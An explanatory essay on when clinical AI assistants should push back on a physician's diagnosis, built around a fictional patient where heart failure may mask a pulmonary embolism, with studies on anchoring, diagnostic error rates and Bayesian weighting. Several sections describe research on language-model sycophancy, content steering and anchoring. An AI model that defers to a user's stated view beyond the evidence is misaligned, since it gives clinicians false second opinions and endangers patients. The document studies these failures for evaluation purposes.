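# Should Clinical AI Assistants Push Back on a Physician's Initial Diagnosis?

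## The question and the terms it needs

A clinical AI assistant is software, now mostly built on large language models, that suggests diagnoses to clinicians or comments on those they already have in mind. A physician who consults one often has an initial hypothesis, the diagnosis she favours before the tests are complete. The assistant can help her act on it or indicate that it may be wrong or incomplete. Pushback means any output of the second kind, from a mild question to a warning that blocks an order until she responds. It is difficult to say when an assistant should push back, because the physician is usually better placed than the software to judge her patient but is sometimes mistaken.

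### A breathless patient

A 72-year-old man with known heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. The triage nurse records the reason for his visit as "SOB/CHF", for shortness of breath and congestive heart failure. The physician reads that line before she meets him. She hears crackles in both lungs, sees swollen ankles and writes "heart failure exacerbation", meaning a flare-up in which the weakened heart lets fluid back up into the lungs. She orders a drug to drain the fluid and a BNP test, a common blood test for such flare-ups.

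Further down, the man's record also includes a hip replacement three weeks ago and a nurse's note that his left calf is three centimetres thicker than his right. Heart failure tends to swell both legs, but one swollen leg after an operation suggests a clot in a deep vein. Such a clot can travel through the heart and lodge in an artery of the lung, which is called a pulmonary embolism. According to the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), pulmonary embolism puts about 470,000 people a year in US hospitals and kills roughly one in five of those at high risk. Physicians find it hard to spot quickly because breathlessness, chest pain and a racing heart occur in many other conditions. Nobody yet knows whether the man has a flare-up, a clot, or both.

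The patient is fictional, but his situation is common. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the reason a nurse recorded at triage, before any physician saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. The researchers wanted to know whether that mention changed what physicians did next. They were looking for anchoring, which is giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. Anchoring is closely related to premature closure, in which a physician stops considering alternatives after finding a plausible diagnosis.

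### How the hypothesis reaches the assistant

Suppose the physician now types her hypothesis into a chat with an assistant. If she writes "72M, heart failure exacerbation, what dose of diuretic?", she treats the diagnosis as settled and asks only about the dose, whereas "I think this is heart failure, what am I missing?" invites a challenge. Either way, the model's input includes "heart failure" but mentions the calf only if she typed that too. A physician who believes the diagnosis is heart failure will probably leave it out.

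Alternatively, the assistant may pick up the hypothesis from the record without anyone asking it anything. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes how health systems are connecting language models to electronic records and starting to use them for diagnostic support. A model that reads the whole record has better evidence than the chat supplied, because the record includes the hip and the calf. It also includes the nurse's "SOB/CHF" and the physician's note. These look like two opinions in favour of heart failure, but the physician may have formed hers partly by reading the nurse's label, and neither entry shows how sure its writer was.

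The remaining option is to withhold the hypothesis until the model has answered. The model receives the case alone and gives its own diagnosis, and the software then shows that answer beside the physician's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. The system was meant to analyse each case independently of the physician, then list where the two agreed and differed and critique each diagnosis. In one arm of the trial, physicians worked first and pasted in the case and their own answers together. The system was instructed to disregard those answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway. Telling a model to ignore a hypothesis is therefore less effective than keeping the hypothesis out of its input. For the breathless man, that would mean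 hiding the triage label as well as the physician's note, and arguably the BNP order too, because it reveals what she suspected.

### Lists and probabilities

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) notes that clinicians typically consider more than one possibility and refine the list as they gather information. The University of Washington textbook *Clinical Reasoning* describes a prioritised differential as the most likely and the most serious explanations, because physicians use it to decide what to test for. A pulmonary embolism can therefore belong near the top even when it is much less probable than heart failure.

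Each new finding changes the probabilities. Suppose the physician, from what she has seen so far, puts the chance of a clot at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. (Of the visits that Ly and colleagues studied, 1.1% ended in a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism within 30 days, so 10% already reflects some suspicion.) She then learns about the swollen calf. Assume, for illustration, that one-sided swelling is four times as common in breathless patients with a clot as in those without. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

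Heart failure may remain the best single guess at that point, but the calf finding changes the next step. Under the new guideline, a patient whose estimated probability of embolism is below 50% should have a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot. If the level is normal, an embolism is unlikely. If it is raised, or if the estimated probability was above 50%, the patient should have a scan of the lung arteries. So an assistant could accept the physician's leading diagnosis and still push back by pointing out that the list of possible diagnoses omits embolism and that a cheap test is missing. Much useful disagreement is probably of this kind, and a study that scores only whose top diagnosis was right will miss it.

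### What a language model does with an opinion

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and the pieces before it. The model receives the physician's hypothesis as text in the prompt, along with the pulse rate and the list of medicines, so its answer depends on the hypothesis too.

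Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. In the standard version, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This training is a large part of why chatbots are polite and stay on the subject. But as Everett and colleagues explain, people may rate agreement and flattery more highly, so the training can also teach a model to agree with users when it should correct them. A model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view beyond what the evidence warrants is called sycophancy.

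The last part of that definition matters a good deal in medicine because the physician has examined the man and the model has not, so her opinion is itself evidence about what is wrong with him. If the model moves towards her view as far as that evidence justifies, this is warranted deference, and training should not remove it. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove sycophancy. To show sycophancy, one has to know roughly what answer the model would have given without her opinion, and how far her opinion should have moved it.

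Lopez and colleagues measured the first of these. They gave models a case alone and counted how many of a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps appeared in the answer. Then they gave the same case with the clinician's reasoning attached, still instructing the model to do its own analysis, and counted again. They call the rise in overlap content steering. It need not be harmful, since a good clinician can steer a model towards the right answer, but it is harder to notice than flattery. If the physician asks for a fresh look at the breathless man and receives a list headed by heart failure with no mention of a clot, she will naturally take it for a second opinion, even though part of it may repeat her own.

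The opposite failure is contrarianism, which means opposing the physician's view equally often whether it is right or wrong. An assistant that asked "could this be a clot?" about every breathless patient would catch some embolisms, but the physician would learn nothing about the particular patient from the question and would soon start skipping it.

### How clinicians use assistants in 2026

Use of clinical AI assistants has grown very fast. The best current numbers are for OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of research published in October 2026, reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 270 million queries from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. About 52% of queries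 concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

Diagnosis matters even when clinicians don't ask about it, because a question about treatment usually assumes one. A physician who asks for a diuretic dose reveals her hypothesis without asking for comment on it, and whether an assistant should comment anyway is one of the harder cases. The researchers also found that clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where their first guesses are probably less reliable.

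Physicians themselves report more modest use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 17% said they used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. These two uses overlap, and the overlap may grow. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that the reference work UpToDate had added a chatbot, that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians, and that Abridge, whose software writes up patient visits, was adding decision support. A tool like Abridge's could pick up the physician's hypothesis as she tells it to the patient, without her asking the assistant anything.

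### The argument for pushback

Lopez and colleagues describe a common hope that language models will work as a safety net, correcting the clinician who is wrong and building on the reasoning of the clinician who is right. Spelled out, the case for an assistant that pushes back rests on four premises:

1. Physicians' first diagnoses are wrong often enough to matter.
2. An assistant can detect some of these errors independently.
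3. Physicians change course when an assistant rightly challenges them.
4. Wrong challenges cost less than right ones gain.

All four are empirical claims, and the following sections test them in turn. An example with invented figures shows how they are related. Suppose the initial hypothesis is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. The assistant challenges 50 of these wrong hypotheses, and the physician corrects 20 of those 50. The assistant also challenges one in ten of the 900 correct hypotheses, which makes 90 needless challenges. More generally, when most first diagnoses are right, even a fairly discerning assistant can be wrong in most of its objections. In this example, pushback is worthwhile only if the average correction does more than four and a half times as much good as the average needless challenge does harm.

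In symbols, let *p* be the share of initial hypotheses that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the assistant challenges, *r* the share of those challenges that lead the physician to the right course, and *f* the share of correct hypotheses that it challenges by mistake. Let *G* be the average gain from a correction and *C* the average cost of a needless challenge. Pushback does more good than harm when

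*p* × *d* × *r* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

The left side is a product, so if any one factor is close to zero, the product is small even when the other factors are large. For example, an assistant that finds every missed clot has no benefit if physicians ignore it.

*G* should be measured against what would have happened without the challenge. Doctors discover many wrong first diagnoses within hours, as results arrive. In those cases a good challenge gains time, which may be worth a lot to a patient with a clot in his lung but very little to one with a sprained wrist.

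The word "independently" also matters in the second premise. An assistant whose answer relies on the physician's hypothesis will tend to miss her errors, even if it scores well on cases where nobody has offered an opinion. A model that hasn't seen her hypothesis can still be less than fully independent if it learned from the same textbooks and makes the same mistakes.

Changing one of these quantities can also change the others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept the software's output without question, raises *r*, but it also raises *C* because physicians abandon correct diagnoses when the assistant challenges them. Too many needless challenges cause alert fatigue, in which physicians habitually dismiss warnings because so many have been of little value. This lowers *r* for good challenges as well.

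*C* depends heavily on the form the challenge takes. The assistant might point out that the breathless man has a swollen left calf and had surgery three weeks ago, and ask whether anyone has considered a clot. If the physician has already thought of it, she loses a few seconds. A hard stop that holds up his diuretic until she orders a scan makes *C* much larger, because it delays his treatment.

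## How often a physician's first diagnosis is wrong, and how much anchoring explains

Physicians start diagnosing almost as soon as a patient starts talking. In the classic study of the subject, *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched experienced doctors interview actors who played patients. The doctors began reasoning before they had collected all the facts. Clinicians typically have three to five candidate diagnoses within about five minutes, and many of their later questions and tests serve to check those candidates.

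This usually works, and it is hard to see how else a busy doctor could proceed. There are thousands of diseases and hundreds of possible tests, and a hypothesis helps her choose the few worth her time. If the breathless man has heart failure, his lungs should crackle and his BNP should be high, so she listens to his chest and orders a BNP test. She also draws on her knowledge of which illnesses are common in people like him. But if she doesn't think of a disease early, she may never test for it, and she may attribute its signs to something else.

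### Admission and discharge diagnoses

One way to check a first diagnosis is to compare what the emergency physician wrote when she admitted a patient with what the ward wrote when he left. Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay*, did this for 755 patients whom emergency physicians at a Swiss university hospital had admitted to internal medicine. The two diagnoses differed substantially in 12.3% of cases. In 9% the emergency diagnosis had dropped off the discharge list altogether, as when constipation turned out to be pancreatitis. In the other 3% it was still on the list, but something else had become the main problem. (The researchers didn't count a diagnosis that had merely become more precise, or a complication that nobody could have foreseen.)

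Other hospitals have similar rates. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) found a discrepancy in 10.1% of 515 admissions in Fribourg. They used a more lenient rule, accepting an emergency diagnosis if it explained the patient's complaint and overlooked no warning signs. *Diagnostic discrepancies between emergency department admissions and hospital discharges among older adults* analysed a US national survey from 2005 to 2010 and found discrepancy rates of 12.5% for patients aged 65 and over and 8.3% for younger adults.

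In about one admission in ten, the diagnosis changes between the emergency department and discharge. This probably underestimates *p*, the share of initial hypotheses that are wrong, at the point when a physician consults an assistant. Patients in Fribourg had spent an average of seven and a half hours in the emergency department, so the admission diagnosis came after a good deal of testing. A hypothesis held ten minutes into the visit has been tested much less. The discharge diagnosis may also be wrong, because ward doctors may accept the emergency diagnosis without questioning it. On the other hand, these studies cover only patients ill enough to be admitted, and first diagnoses of minor problems such as sprained wrists are presumably more accurate.

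In Bern, 8.6% of patients whose diagnosis changed died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the others, although the first group was no older or sicker on arrival by the usual measures. This doesn't prove that misdiagnosis caused the extra deaths, because an illness that is hard to recognise may also be hard to treat. In Fribourg, patients whose diagnosis changed also died more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

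### Errors and harm

Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, counted an error only when there had been a missed opportunity to reach a correct and timely diagnosis. A diagnosis that changed only because the decisive sign appeared on the third day, for example, would not count. Two internists read the records of 347 general medical inpatients in Switzerland, and the team settled on an error in 52 of them (15%). The two internists initially agreed that there was an error in just 18 records and disagreed about 48, so the final count depended heavily on how they and their senior colleagues resolved those disagreements.

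American researchers have found higher rates among sicker patients. Colliver (2024), in *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults*, reports that Andrew Auerbach and colleagues reviewed 2,428 patients at 29 academic hospitals, all of whom had died or gone to intensive care after admission. They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%, more often delayed than missed, and judged that an error had contributed to about one death in 15. The 23% applies only to these patients, and excludes anyone who went to intensive care straight from the emergency department, though people sometimes quote it as the hospital error rate. The study's senior author said in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study doesn't give the overall frequency. For a broader group, HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports an estimate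 by Anuj Dalal and colleagues that one in 14 general medical patients experiences a harmful diagnostic error in hospital.

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known national estimate, that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because doctors miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late. The researchers multiplied the number of new cases of major vascular events, infections and cancers by published rates of error and serious harm, then scaled up to all diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to about a million, and a stricter way of counting cases gives 549,000. On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of patients who had one of these dangerous diseases. The estimate excludes harm from false alarms, such as needless scans and treatment, so it bears on the potential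 benefit of an assistant's good challenges but not the potential harm of its bad ones.

In that work, the error rate for blood clots in the veins, including those that reach the lungs, is 20.4%. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, estimated a rate of 4.0% for pulmonary embolism (clots that reach the lungs). They used insurance claims for 302,837 emergency hospitalisations of Americans aged 65 and over with one of ten high-risk conditions to count how many of these patients an emergency department had seen and sent home in the previous nine days. They then subtracted the number of visits that similar people would be expected to make by coincidence. The rate across all ten conditions was 3.2%.

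Most of the gap between 20.4% and 4.0% probably comes from what each group counted. Suppose the physician admits the breathless man for heart failure and somebody finds the clot two days later. He would count as an error in a study of late diagnoses but not in the claims data, because nobody sent him home. The larger figure is more relevant to a clinical assistant, which would be advising the physician during those two days, although it also includes clots that never left the leg. Lin and colleagues are right to be wary of some larger totals, though. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, Newman-Toker's group estimated that 5.7% of all US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, and Lin and colleagues point out that this extrapolates from four small studies, none done in the United States.

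### What the triage label changed

None of these figures show why the diagnosis was wrong. Ly and colleagues' study of heart failure patients is unusual because it isolates one possible cause in real emergency care.

The study covered emergency visits from 2011 to 2018. The triage nurse's line mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits and not in the other 103,627. The researchers excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner, because they might already have been receiving treatment for a clot. They adjusted for age, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery, fast heart rate, low oxygen and the severity of the heart failure. They also compared each physician's visits with other visits to the same physician, so differences between cautious and relaxed doctors couldn't produce the result.

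| After adjustment | Label mentions heart failure | Label does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any test for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes from arrival to that test, if done | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

With the label, physicians tested for a clot about a third less often, took 15 minutes longer when they did test, and ordered more BNP tests.

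The last row matters most because about the same share of patients turned out to have a clot within 30 days whether or not the nurses had written "CHF". Testing the "CHF" patients less would have been good medicine if they really were less likely to have a clot. The label apparently did not predict that risk, but the physicians acted as if it did. The confidence interval runs from about a fifth less risk to a third more, and even a fifth less risk would not obviously justify a third less testing.

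This result also depends on the assumption that a clot found in week three was already there at the emergency visit, but some clots will have formed later. An equal rate at 30 days doesn't mean that the delay was harmless, because the researchers didn't know whether the patients with late diagnoses fared worse. The doctor may be reacting to the patient rather than to the nurse's note, since a man who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. The records lacked some things a physician would notice, such as whether one leg or both were swollen.

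The adjusted difference in embolisms found in the emergency department is 0.15 percentage points, or about seven patients among the 4,392 visits with the heart failure label. Across the whole sample, the unadjusted counts show 891 embolisms that doctors diagnosed only after the emergency visit. So even if the label caused the entire difference, it accounts for less than 1% of the late diagnoses. Ly and colleagues also think its overall contribution is small. This estimate doesn't measure anchoring in general, because every patient had heart failure in the record and a physician could anchor on that without the nurse's label. But it does suggest that removing the misleading label wouldn't prevent most of the late diagnoses.

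Anchoring may also not be the right word. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates it from confirmation bias, which affects what evidence people look for next. Physicians who order more heart failure tests and fewer clot tests seem to show some of both.

### Premature closure and confidence

The usual evidence that physicians settle on a diagnosis too early comes from studies of known errors. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors by internists, drawn from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors to identify the causes. Most cases had several, including failures of communication and organisation. The most common cognitive cause was premature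 closure, which means accepting a diagnosis too early, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

Later work has often repeated the first half of that finding. *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (Ely, 2012) also calls premature closure the most common cognitive error in practice. In the Swiss wards that Marx and colleagues studied, doctors considered the right diagnosis late or not at all in 77% of the error cases, and put too much weight on a competing diagnosis in half of them.

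One of those cases suggests that simply mentioning clots more often isn't the answer. A patient came in with a fever, a racing heart and a red, swollen, blistered leg. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection and also started a blood thinner because they couldn't rule out a pulmonary embolism. When the patient got worse overnight, they blamed the suspected embolism. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue under the skin, and surgeons operated the next morning.

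A physician who feels unsure of a diagnosis might reconsider it. Ashley Meyer and colleagues tested whether physicians feel less sure when they are likely to be wrong. They gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each (HealthDay, *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy*, 2013). The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones (also quoted in Isabel Healthcare, *Patients’ Diagnostic Accuracy is Better than Physicians!*, 2013). Their confidence averaged 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests.

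The 6% figure is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the researchers chose hard cases and the physicians couldn't examine anyone. The comparison between confidence and accuracy is more informative. When a physician writes "I'm fairly sure this is heart failure," an assistant can tell how confident she is, but her confidence may be only weak evidence of what the patient has.

### Bias or missing knowledge

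Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argued in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017) that gaps in knowledge cause more errors than biases do, and that both slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking can lead to errors.

Part of their case is that bias is easy to find in hindsight. A doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has almost always stopped looking before finding the right one, so a reviewer who knows the outcome can nearly always call the error "premature closure". If she stopped because she didn't know that the other disease could look like this, the label is accurate but doesn't explain the error. Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested how outcomes affect reviewers in *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2017) by showing physicians accounts of diagnostic work-ups with different outcomes. The physicians saw more bias when the outcome revealed that the diagnosis had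 been wrong, and they often disagreed about which biases they were seeing.

That is a serious problem for studies that begin from errors, including the 100 cases from 2005. It applies equally to a registry study, cited in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, that found anchoring to be the most prominent bias among patients whose diagnosis had changed. Those patients had all deteriorated within 48 hours of going to an ordinary ward, and the study had no matching group of patients who had done well. Hautz and colleagues add that much of the remaining evidence comes from written cases designed to trick physicians into a bias. Such cases show that physicians can be tricked, but not how often this happens on a normal shift or whether the same habits of thought also produce most of the correct diagnoses.

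The triage study is probably the best reply. It compared visits to the same physician rather than relying on reviewers to look for bias in charts. The physician presumably knew as much about pulmonary embolism when the nurse wrote "SOB" as when the nurse wrote "SOB/CHF", so the physician's knowledge can't account for the difference. It also seems unlikely that many emergency physicians miss clots because they don't know about them.

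But a physician may know what a pulmonary embolism is and still be unsure which findings distinguish it from a flare-up of heart failure. She then has less reason to abandon her first idea when a swollen calf turns up, so her ignorance would look like anchoring. The two causes are therefore harder to separate than the two sides sometimes suggest, and counting errors as "bias" or "knowledge" is unlikely to settle the dispute. Ackfeld and colleagues, for example, report in their introduction that reviewers of malpractice claims most often blamed inadequate knowledge, skills or reasoning, but say in their closing remarks that most errors stem from reasoning rather than lack of knowledge.

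### Whether teaching or reflection helps

There is only poor evidence that teaching doctors to recognise bias reduces their errors, as it should if bias were separate from gaps in knowledge. In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (2014), Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students about common biases and how to counter them, but these students made no fewer errors than students who hadn't been taught. Norman and colleagues concluded from their review that training people to spot biases doesn't reduce errors, but that helping them reorganise what they know has small but fairly consistent benefits.

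Reflection on a particular case looks more promising. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues studied a related bias, the tendency to diagnose a disease one has seen recently. After residents had met a disease in one exercise, the more experienced among them tended to diagnose it again in cases that only resembled it. They did better when they went back over those cases and listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. In a later experiment, published in 2020, Mamede's group first taught residents the features that distinguish diseases that look alike. These residents were then less likely to make the mistake. Because more knowledge protected them against a bias, it is hard to draw a strict line between bias and knowledge.

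Ly and colleagues suggest the same kind of remedy for triage. They also suggest a simpler one, giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms and keeping diagnoses out of the visit reason. Ely, Graber and Croskerry favour checklists. A general checklist would make a doctor pause and reconsider, and a specific one would list the diagnoses she must not miss for a given symptom. They argue that checklists are most useful when a case seems familiar, because doctors are then comfortable and most prone to overconfidence. The argument is sensible, but a checklist for breathlessness would list embolism for every breathless patient, which is very close to what the contrarian assistant would do. Marx and colleagues describe past efforts against specific causes of error as having mixed results.

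The experiments with residents suggest that an AI assistant would achieve little by warning a physician about anchoring. It would probably help more to tell the physician that a flare-up of heart failure rarely makes just one calf swell.

### Where first diagnoses fail

Diagnostic error rates average one in ten but vary widely by disease and specialty. The rates that Newman-Toker and colleagues used were 1.5% for heart attacks, for which doctors have a quick test and a well-practiced routine, 17.5% for strokes, and 62.1% for spinal abscesses, which are rare and at first resemble ordinary back pain. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* gives rates of 2% to 5% for radiologists and pathologists, who diagnose from images and tissue, and up to 15% for family, internal and emergency medicine.

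Errors are also more common in patients with several illnesses. Marx and colleagues found them in 21% of patients with three or more active conditions and in 9% of the rest. In a patient like the breathless man, who has a bad heart and a new hip, one known disease can easily hide another. Patients with vague complaints such as weakness may be the hardest to diagnose, and Ackfeld and colleagues cite an error rate of up to 64% for them. Since *p* appears on both sides of the earlier inequality, the same challenge could be well worth making in one of these groups and a nuisance in another.

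Experience made less difference in these studies than one might expect. Hautz and colleagues found that fixed characteristics of the physician didn't readily predict a changed diagnosis. Ackfeld and colleagues found no significant effect of months spent in emergency medicine, but their physicians were 28 years old on average and discussed every case with a senior colleague, so the study was comparing fairly inexperienced physicians who were well supervised. They also cite an older study in which interns' diagnoses changed more often than residents'. Patients whom a specialist had also seen in the emergency department had 70% lower odds of a discrepancy. Specialists may have been right more often, or ward doctors may have been reluctant to overrule them.

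The physician's own impression of the case was a better predictor of a changed diagnosis. In Bern, the odds of a change were three times as high when physicians had rated the patient as atypical for the diagnosis they gave. In Fribourg, the odds rose by about 40% for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale, though this result was less stable. Physicians often seem to notice that something doesn't fit even when their stated confidence barely changes, as in Meyer's experiment. A note that reads "heart failure exacerbation" doesn't record that impression, so an assistant would have to ask for it.

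## How much weight a physician's stated diagnosis deserves

Suppose an assistant has read the breathless man's record and lists pulmonary embolism second, after heart failure. The physician writes, "I think this is heart failure," and the assistant's next list leaves embolism out. The transcript doesn't show whether anything went wrong, because the change could be warranted deference, sycophancy, anchoring or content steering. The way to find out is to run the case again with one thing changed.

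### Four explanations for one answer

Evaluators can test whether an assistant's deference is warranted by varying what the physician could know. Her opinion should change the assistant's answer if she has examined the patient, but barely change it if she has read only the triage note that the assistant has also read. An assistant whose answer changes only in the first case is treating her opinion as evidence.

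Evaluators can test a model for sycophancy by presenting the same diagnosis as the user's own and then as a colleague's, keeping the wording, credentials and examination the same. The evidence is identical, so if the model shifts further toward the diagnosis when it is the user's, the extra shift is sycophancy. This test is a little too lenient, because a model that gives everyone's opinions too much weight will pass it and still mislead the physician.

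A model can be sycophantic in this sense without having anything like a wish to please. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on factual questions. A user's false belief shifted the models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would see them. The researchers conclude that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the prompt, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

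Models can anchor even when nobody has offered an opinion, which can be tested by removing the opinion and changing the order of the findings. *CLIMB* (2026) ran a similar test using simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other one. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in triage, where the patient's main complaint comes first. Models can also anchor on their own guesses. In a case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model kept its diagnosis of infection through three rounds and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. Training a model to flatter less would probably not prevent this kind of anchoring.

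Content steering describes what appears in the answer, whatever the cause. Suppose the physician's plan includes a thyroid test, and the assistant has been told to do its own analysis. It keeps all its probabilities the same but now recommends a thyroid test, which it never does when it works alone. It hasn't deferred to her about the diagnosis, but part of its supposedly independent plan came from her. Some overlap would occur without steering, though. In the cases Lopez and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the models' answers contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses before the models had seen them.

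### The opinion as evidence

An assistant can treat the physician's opinion like the swollen calf, as a finding that is more common with one disease than with another. In a new example with invented figures, suppose that on the record alone heart failure is 70% likely, embolism 15% and everything else 15%. Suppose also that physicians who examine such patients diagnose heart failure in 80% of those who have it and in 40% of those who have an embolism. That diagnosis is then twice as common with heart failure as with embolism, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2.

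Before she speaks, the odds of embolism against heart failure are 15 to 70. Afterwards they are

15 × 0.4 to 70 × 0.8, or 6 to 56.

If we consider only these two diagnoses, the probability of embolism falls from about 18% to about 10%. If we include other diagnoses, and physicians also name heart failure in 40% of patients who have neither condition, the probability of embolism falls to 9%. An assistant would be right to make this adjustment, because keeping embolism at 18% would ignore evidence.

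The likelihood ratio depends on how much more often she diagnoses heart failure in patients who have it than in patients with an embolism, not on how often she is right overall. A physician who diagnosed heart failure in every patient like this would be right 70% of the time, but her diagnosis would give no information about which disease a patient has. The triage label makes physicians more likely to diagnose heart failure even when the patient has an embolism. If reading "SOB/CHF" led them to diagnose heart failure in 70% of embolism cases instead of 40%, the ratio would drop to about 1.1 and the probability of embolism would stay at about 16%.

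### Agreeing on the diagnosis and still asking for a test

At 10%, embolism is much less likely than heart failure, but it may still be worth testing for. Kline and colleagues estimated in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) that a D-dimer test is worthwhile above a probability of 1.8%, and the man's probability is more than five times that. Below 1.8%, according to the trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a raised result would oblige the physician to order a scan that is likely to do more harm than good.

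It is normal for physicians to test for embolism without expecting to find it. In the full text of the new embolism guideline, Creager and co-authors (2026) note that fewer than 10% of the patients physicians evaluate for embolism have it.

To make the test unnecessary, the physician's opinion would have to lower the probability of embolism below 1.8%, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 12. Physicians who name heart failure in 80% of true cases would have to name it in fewer than 7% of embolism cases, a high standard for an opinion formed before the results are back.

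For an ordinary breathless patient, though, a physician's lack of suspicion may be nearly enough reason to skip the test. The 2004 study also followed 382 breathless patients in whom nobody suspected an embolism, and 2% of them had one, which is close to the threshold. But the man in the example is over 50, has one swollen leg and had surgery three weeks ago, so he fails at least three of the eight criteria that Kline's group proposed for skipping the test.

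Doctors already use rules that give the physician's opinion a set weight. In the guideline's version of the Wells score for embolism, the score rises by 3 points if she thinks embolism is more likely than the alternatives, compared with 1.5 for recent surgery. The YEARS rule uses her opinion to decide how to read the D-dimer result. If she thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis, or if the patient has signs of a clot in the leg or is coughing up blood, any result above 500 micrograms per litre leads to a scan. Otherwise the cut-off is 1,000. A patient with a result of 700 could therefore be scanned or not depending only on her opinion, but her opinion doesn't replace the test.

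*Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* reports an objection by Aberegg and colleagues that the Wells item puts a subjective judgement into a score that should be objective. The article's three patients all had embolisms that the Wells score failed to flag. The revised Geneva score, which the guideline also lists, leaves out the physician's opinion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

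The ratio of 2 was for a physician who had examined the man. If she has only read his record, her opinion is a second reading of evidence the model has already used. If the model had extracted everything useful from the record, the ratio would be exactly 1, because a physician with only that record would be just as likely to say "heart failure" whether or not he had a clot. Real models make mistakes, so her reading may still correct the model's, but it is much weaker evidence than a new finding.

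This mistake is easy to make with medical records because they often repeat diagnoses. The nurse's label, the physician's note, a referral and a handover summary might all mention heart failure. If a model treated each mention as an independent opinion with a ratio of 2, the probability of embolism would fall from 18% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.6%, then 1.3%. Four mentions would put it below the testing threshold, even though all four might come from one line written at triage.

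A retrospective study at a public hospital in New York gives some idea of how useful a second opinion based on the same record is. In *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer*, two reviewers applied the Wells score to the same patients and disagreed about 24% of them. Their results were identical on the revised Geneva score, which, unlike the Wells score, doesn't include the reviewer's opinion. Embolism was present in 10% of patients whom both reviewers classed as unlikely to have it, 16% of those they disagreed about, and 29% of those both classed as likely to have it.

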